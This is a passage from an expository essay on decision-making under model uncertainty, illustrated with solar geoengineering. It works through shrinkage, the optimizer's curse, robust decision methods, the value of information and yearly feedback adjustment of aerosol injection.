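so the predicted 10 points become 2. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. If similar programmes had raised scores by 3 points on average, the analyst would move a fifth of the way from 3 to 10 and expect 4.4.

The estimate falls so far because an error of 10 is typical for this model, while a true effect of 10 would be twice the usual size for such programmes. If effects and errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is uncertain by about 4.5 points, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the programme lowers scores.

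Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. Suppose a second programme has a predicted effect of only 4 points, but from a method that is typically off by 2. Its weight is 25 ÷ 29, or 0.86, so its estimate shrinks to 3.4 points, which is higher than the shrunken estimate for the programme with a predicted effect of 10.

The error in this formula is the error in predicted effects, which a forecasting record usually doesn't measure. To estimate it, the analyst needs cases in which someone tried an action after a model had predicted its effect, like the HIV programmes and school grants described earlier. For an action on a global scale, an estimate from those cases is probably too low.

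### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a further bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with random errors of typical size 1, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst expects a gain where there is none. With ten options, it averages 1.54. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is usually high partly because its error was favourable.

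Only errors that differ between options have this effect. A model that overstates the cooling from every injection strategy by the same amount would still lead to the right choice. The optimizer's curse is also weaker when the true differences between options are large. That finding still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some numbers affected by a mistake in their simulation.

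Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage as the remedy, calling it "disciplined skepticism". *SAGE* (2026) applies it to a system that improves a language model's prompts by testing several versions and keeping the winner. The winners' measured gains came to 29.4 per cent when chained together. The paper treats that total as too optimistic and shrinks each gain heavily, because the measurement noise was larger than the real differences between versions.

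Shrinkage can mislead if the prior is wrong. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that shrunken estimates stay accurate, however noisy the data, if the prior is right. But if the prior assumes small effects and the true effects are large, the method shrinks the estimates too much, and the unadjusted estimates compare more favorably. In the tutoring example, raising the prior spread from 5 to 20 points raises the weight to 0.8 and the estimate from 2 to 8.

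An unprecedented action has no past cases from which to take a prior, so the analyst has to argue for one. A prior centred on zero effect would be unreasonable for the global cooling from SAI, since volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet several times. It is more defensible for a predicted change in one region's rainfall. But shrinkage reduces predicted harms as well as predicted benefits. If it cuts a predicted gain of 10 to 2, it also cuts a predicted loss of 10 to 2. Someone worried about a drought should therefore look at the spread that remains after shrinkage, as well as the new central estimate.

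### Doing less than the model recommends

Sometimes the question is how much to do. The economist William Brainard studied this for government policy in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Suppose the outcome is k × dose and the target is T. If k is certain, the best dose is T ÷ k. If k is uncertain, with average k and typical error s, the average squared miss is

(k × dose − T)² + s² × dose².

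The second term grows with the dose, because an uncertain effect per unit matters more when there are more units. The dose with the smallest average squared miss is

dose = kT ÷ (k² + s²).

For k = 1 and s = 0.5 this is 0.8T, so the policymaker should aim a fifth short of the target. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised policymakers to work out the best policy while ignoring the uncertainty "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), he thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust.

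Uncertainty about other influences on the outcome does not call for a smaller dose. An outside shock that shifts the outcome by the same unknown amount at every dose adds the same amount to the average squared error whichever dose is chosen. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, contrasts it with Brainard's result. So a poor record at predicting the effects of actions is a reason to do less, but a poor forecasting record in itself is not.

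Brainard's rule would reduce the SAI dose only modestly. If a fixed injection cools the planet by 0.7 to 1.4°C, and those figures lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, the rule lowers the dose by a tenth. It assumes that too much cooling is as bad as too little and that larger doses do no other harm. Side effects such as ozone loss are probably a stronger reason for a small dose than uncertainty about the cooling.

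### When uncertainty calls for doing more

Engineers who design control systems often guard against the worst case instead of the average one. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach, called *robust control*, into economics. The planner picks the policy that does best if the model is wrong in the most damaging way, within stated limits. In Brainard's example, suppose that k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so the average is still 1 and the typical error is still 0.5.

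| Dose | Outcome if k = 0.5 | Outcome if k = 1.5 | Average squared miss | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8T | 0.4T | 1.2T | 0.20T² | 0.6T |
| T | 0.5T | 1.5T | 0.25T² | 0.5T |

The smaller dose does better on average, but the full dose has the smaller worst miss. The two planners agree about the facts and disagree only about how to weigh the misses.

Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can also justify acting more strongly. Suppose inflation is above target, and 80 per cent of the gap will survive into next year. The squared gap next year will be 0.64 times this year's. If the surviving share is instead equally likely to be 60 or 100 per cent, the squared gap will average 0.68 times this year's. Leaving a gap today is therefore worse on average, so the central bank should close more of it now. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) credits a more general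 version of this result to the economist Ulf Söderström (2002). It also argues that caution can be self-defeating. If people expect the bank to respond weakly, they expect more inflation, and the bank ends up acting just as strongly as it would have without the caution, with inflation further from its target.

The same unknown can affect both the problem and the remedy. Suppose greenhouse gases warm the planet by S × G and particles cool it by S × P, where S is the climate's uncertain sensitivity. Setting P equal to G removes the warming whatever the value of S, so uncertainty about S is no reason to use fewer particles. Real models don't fit this exactly, but MacMartin, Kravitz and Rasch (2015), in *On solar geoengineering and climate uncertainty*, found that 12 climate models' disagreements about greenhouse warming and about the response to solar geoengineering partly cancelled.

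### Choosing between doing nothing, a pilot and full scale

Shrinkage and Brainard's rule both need an estimate of the size of the model's error. When nobody can supply one, a planner can compare what each option would yield if the model is right and if it is wrong. In the table below, an option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same case.

| Option | Model right | Model wrong | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
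|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pilot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Full scale | 10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |

*Expected value* weights the payoffs by their probabilities. If p is the chance that the model is right, the pilot is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and full scale is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. The pilot beats doing nothing when p is above 0.25, and full scale beats the pilot when p is above about 0.73. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst-case payoff, which is doing nothing. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is the pilot.

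Calculating expected value requires a probability that the model is right. Even when nobody has firm probabilities, the philosopher John Broome advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* finds this rather bold for environmental decisions, and cites the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the answer can depend on whether someone gives a catastrophe a non-negligible probability. The size of the catastrophe also matters. If a wrong model could cause a loss of 200 at full scale instead of 20, intervening at full scale would require a 97 per cent chance that the model is right.

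The probability does not always have to be exact. If experts put p anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice, because the pilot has the highest expected value throughout that range. The disagreement does matter if their estimates run from 0.2 to 0.8. A cautious version of the rule then compares the options by their lowest expected value, which is 0 for doing nothing, −0.2 for the pilot and −14 for full scale, so doing nothing comes out slightly ahead.

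Maximin needs no probabilities, but it depends only on each option's worst payoff. A planner using it would reject the pilot even if the pilot's payoff with a right model were 3,000. α-maximin instead takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best payoffs. With only two cases, the weight on the best payoff plays the same role as p, so choosing that weight amounts to choosing a probability.

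Economists have applied minimax regret to climate policy because it needs no weights for competing climate models. Its drawback is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose the table also included a reckless programme that gains 30 if the model is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. The best payoff when the model is right would then be 30 instead of 10, so the largest regret would be 30 for doing nothing, 27 for the pilot and 20 for full scale. The reckless programme would be rejected because its largest regret is 100, but adding it would change the recommendation from the pilot to full scale.

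### Looking for choices that hold up

Some analysts start from the options and ask under what conditions each one fails. Yakov Ben-Haim's *information-gap theory* measures how wrong a best guess could be before an option stops being good enough. Suppose the best guess for p is 0.9, and an expected value of zero is good enough. Full scale then has an expected value of 7 and the pilot 2.6. But full scale falls below zero once p drops under 0.67, while the pilot stays above it until p reaches 0.25. The choice depends on whether the planner prefers full scale's higher expected value at the best guess or the pilot's greater room for error.

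*Robust decision making* extends this to many uncertainties at once. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to find better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts simulate each strategy in a very large number of plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, redesign the strategy, and simulate it again. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, also includes ethical disagreements. Analysts find which combinations of ethical and factual views change the ranking of the options, and look for actions that hold up across many of them.

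A much smaller version for SAI could have six futures, in which the cooling per tonne is low, middling or high and monsoon rain changes a little or a lot. A programme with a fixed injection reaches its temperature target only when the cooling per tonne is middling, so it succeeds only in the future where the monsoon also changes little. A programme that adjusts the injection succeeds in all three futures with a small monsoon change and fails in the other three. Better estimates of cooling per tonne would therefore add little once the injection is adjustable. The monsoon remains a problem, and the programme could be redesigned to stop injecting if monsoon rain declines by a set amount.

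Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on a problem like climate change. That seems right when the search delays a decision. But robust decision making still relies on models to simulate the futures it tests strategies against, so it can't reveal a failure that all the simulations leave out. Someone also has to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as good enough. If analysts include enough extreme futures, no strategy will qualify. Comparing strategies by counting the futures in which each succeeds implicitly treats every future as equally likely.

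### Finding out first

A planner may be able to postpone part of the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a town that doesn't know how far the sea will rise. It can build a low sea wall now and raise it later, which is clearly the best choice if waiting has no disadvantage. Often, though, opportunities disappear during the delay.

The *value of information* measures how much waiting for an answer is worth. If p is 0.5 in the table of payoffs, the pilot is the best choice and is worth 1. A planner who could learn for certain whether the model is right would choose full scale when it is (10) and nothing when it isn't (0), for an average of 5, so perfect information is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

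Real tests are imperfect. If a test is correct 80 per cent of the time, p is 0.8 after a favourable result, and full scale is worth 4. After an unfavourable result, p is 0.2 and it is best to do nothing. The average is 2, compared with 1 without the test, so the test is worth 1. A test has value only if its result could change the decision. One that is correct only 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the pilot remains the best choice whatever the result.

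Harding, Belaia and Keith (2023) applied this reasoning in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, using a model that combines the economy and the climate. They estimate that cutting the uncertainty about how well solar geoengineering works by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, mostly through less climate damage. This figure deserves a heavy discount because many economists think this type of model represents uncertainty badly, and because the estimate covers only how well the technique works, not who would control it. Even a hundredth of the figure would be far more than the cost of Reflective's research plan.

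How much a pilot could reveal depends on its size and duration. In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) simulated small programmes by dimming the sun in a climate model on cycles of 2 to 64 years. Switching the dimming on and off makes its effect easier to separate from slow trends. A ten-year test with about a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide could show with 90 per cent confidence that the climate's response is no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. That is a loose limit, since the response in their model was 2.2°C. Estimating the response to within about 25 per cent would take several decades, even with a considerably stronger test, and estimating the effect on regional rainfall would take longer.

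Short cycles also give misleading results for rainfall. For the same change in temperature, rainfall over India changed about six times as much with a two-year cycle as with a 64-year one. A government that judged SAI by a short pilot might abandon it because of a drought that sustained use would not cause. A short test also cannot detect effects that take many decades to appear, such as changes in ocean circulation.

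### Correcting the dose each year

People regularly control systems they don't fully understand. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system*, address a question attributed to the atmospheric scientist Ron Prinn: "How can you engineer a system whose behaviour you don't understand?" Their answer is feedback, which means measuring the result and adjusting the input, as heart pacemakers and aircraft controls do.

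Suppose a model predicts that one unit of particles cools the planet by 1°C, and the target is 1°C of cooling. The managers inject one unit in the first year. Each year after that, they take the previous year's dose and add the target minus the cooling they measured. The table shows the cooling in °C for each of four ways the model could be wrong, assuming the climate responds within the year.

| True cooling per unit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
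|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Year 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Year 3 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 2.5 | −2.38 |
| Year 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | −4.06 |

This kind of feedback can work when the model is badly wrong about the size of an effect, but not when it is wrong about the direction. It corrects for a model that is wrong by half in either direction, whereas a fixed dose would have missed by 0.5°C every year. If the particles are two and a half times as strong as the model predicts, the managers overreact, stop completely, then start again. Halving each correction would fix that, but would slow the approach to the target if the particles are weaker than predicted. If the particles warm the planet, the managers keep adding more of what is causing the problem, and smaller corrections only slow the damage.

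Climate scientists have tested yearly adjustment of solar geoengineering by designing a controller in one climate model and trying it in another that stands in for the real world. *Explicit feedback and the management of uncertainty in meeting climate objectives* (2014) reports that yearly adjustment missed the global target by much less than a fixed schedule did, especially when the designers had the climate's sensitivity wrong. According to *Scientists develop feedback technique to manage uncertainties in solar geoengineering* (2014), the researchers could run the design model as often as they liked but ran each simulation in the stand-in only once, since a real government would get only one attempt.

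In *Geoengineering as a design problem*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2016) tested a controller that adjusted the sunlight reaching each polar region to hold the Arctic's temperature steady and keep the tropical rain belt in place. In the model used to design it, the controller eventually dimmed the Arctic by about 14 per cent and brightened the Antarctic. In a second model, it dimmed the Arctic by only 7 per cent and dimmed the Antarctic as well. It met both goals in both models, although its design did not account for how differently the second would respond. Kravitz and colleagues attribute this to knowing the direction of each response, for example that dimming one hemisphere pushes the rain belt towards the other.

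The simulated controllers in that study changed sunlight directly, and no known technique can brighten the Antarctic. *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations* (Henry, Haywood and colleagues, 2023) tested a more realistic controller, which injected sulphur dioxide at four latitudes. It had targets for the global temperature and for the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. In one model, the controller met all three targets. In the other, it met the first two after about ten years but never met the third, and the Arctic went on warming.

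The injection programmes also differed greatly between the two models. By 2070, 82 per cent of the injection was in the southern hemisphere in one model and 27 per cent in the other. Part of the trouble in the second model was that injecting at 15°N and at 30°N had nearly the same effect on temperature, so small errors led the controller to make large changes in where it injected.

### Where feedback fails

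Out-of-date figures can make the temperature swing up and down even when the model is exactly right. Suppose one unit does cool the planet by 1°C, but the managers' figures are a year old. Starting from no injection, they add a unit, then another because the figures still show no cooling. The planet cools by 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0°C in successive years, and the cycle repeats forever. MacMartin and colleagues compare this to impatiently turning the taps of an unfamiliar shower. Managers can avoid the cycle by making smaller corrections, but then they take longer to correct for a wrong model.

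The effects of natural variability are harder to avoid. If a year is warm by chance, the managers add particles that may take effect after the warm spell has ended. Averaging the temperature over several years filters out some of the noise but makes the information older. MacMartin and colleagues show that some amplification of natural swings is unavoidable. They also point out that this would happen even without a formal scheme, because a government that had missed its target for several years would probably want to change the dose anyway.

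The noise is worst for the effects that people would care about most. MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, simulated SAI holding warming at 1.5°C and compared this with a world that reached the same temperature with less greenhouse gas. The difference in global rainfall exceeded natural variability after 11 years. In many regions, the differences in temperature and rainfall still did not exceed it by 2100, so feedback could not correct them in that time.

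Petchetti and Visioni (November 2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical classifier on yearly temperature, rain and sea ice to identify which of five injection strategies was in use. All five strategies held the planet to 1°C above pre-industrial levels. The classifier needed 8 to 14 years to tell them apart reliably, and its best version was right 87 per cent of the time in its best year, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It learned from simulations by the same climate model that produced the test cases. People monitoring the real planet would not have that advantage, so they would probably need longer.

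One response is to apply tight feedback only to steps that people can measure quickly. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would require an SAI system to let its operators measure the forcing and adjust it within months. That would deal with much of the uncertainty about droplets and winds, but operators would still have to rely on models and slow observation to learn how the forcing affects rainfall.

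Feedback also depends on being able to undo mistakes. If a drought in the third year of a programme causes a famine or an extinction, a better dose in the fifth year can't reverse those losses. Even an immediate stop would take about a year to have its full effect, and stopping a large programme would risk the rapid warming described earlier. The case for learning by doing is therefore strongest for small doses, but their effects are the hardest to measure, and a better controller would not resolve that conflict.

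### Doubting the alternative as well

Doubts about a model apply to its prediction of what happens without the action as well as with it. MacMartin and colleagues (2013) agree that ignorance about the climate is a good reason for caution, but say this applies to continued emissions as well as geoengineering. Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019), in *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and ignorance, where people can't list the possible outcomes. They argue that solar geoengineering has to be judged against a warming climate that already involves ignorance.

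In a model by Harding and colleagues, overconfidence in solar geoengineering is costly because it leads governments to cut emissions too little and inject too much aerosol. But they also find that ruling it out too early, through too little confidence, can cost roughly as much.

This objection is right that "do nothing" should not have a guaranteed payoff of zero, as it does in the table above. But the models' predictions for sustained injection are more doubtful than those for greenhouse warming, because they have no comparable track record. Besides doing nothing or using SAI, a government that fears severe warming can cut emissions faster, and the models' predictions about the effect of that are better supported.

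### Precaution for and against

Many people would respond to these calculations by invoking the *precautionary principle*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it popular but ill-defined, and it can support opposite conclusions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A supporter of SAI can treat climate change as the threat and SAI as the measure, while an opponent can treat SAI as the threat and a ban as the measure.

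Turning the principle into a formula such as maximin does not settle the matter. Suppose the worst case for unchecked warming is a loss of 40 and the worst case for the side effects of SAI is a loss of 30. Maximin then favors SAI. If the worst case for the side effects is a loss of 50, it favors not using SAI. Although maximin uses no probabilities, its result here depends entirely on the two worst-case figures, which are among the least certain numbers in the problem.

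In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version, which uses maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. These conditions are sensible, and they fit an experiment that might destroy the atmosphere for a modest gain. They do not fit the choice about SAI well, because a world without SAI may have unacceptable outcomes too.

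### What would replace the model?

A government that sets a model aside still has to predict what its action would do. It will then rely on somebody's judgement, and the evidence about unaided judgement is discouraging. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of simple formulas with experts, mostly clinicians, at predicting things such as a patient's diagnosis or future behaviour. The formulas did clearly better in nearly half of the comparisons, the experts did clearly better in only eight, and the two did about equally well in the rest.

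Those tasks repeat, and past cases exist from which to build a formula, so they are weaker evidence about an unprecedented action. A person may judge something new better than a formula can, because a person can notice a process that the formula leaves out. But the experts who failed to predict which gym programmes would work were also judging something new. An expert's judgement also rests on assumptions about causes, which outsiders can't inspect or rerun as they can a computer model's.

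For most decisions, adjusting the model's output is probably better than choosing between the model and an expert. An expert who thinks the model overstates an effect can say by how much, and why, before anyone acts. If the government then runs a pilot, it can check both the model's prediction and the expert's adjustment.
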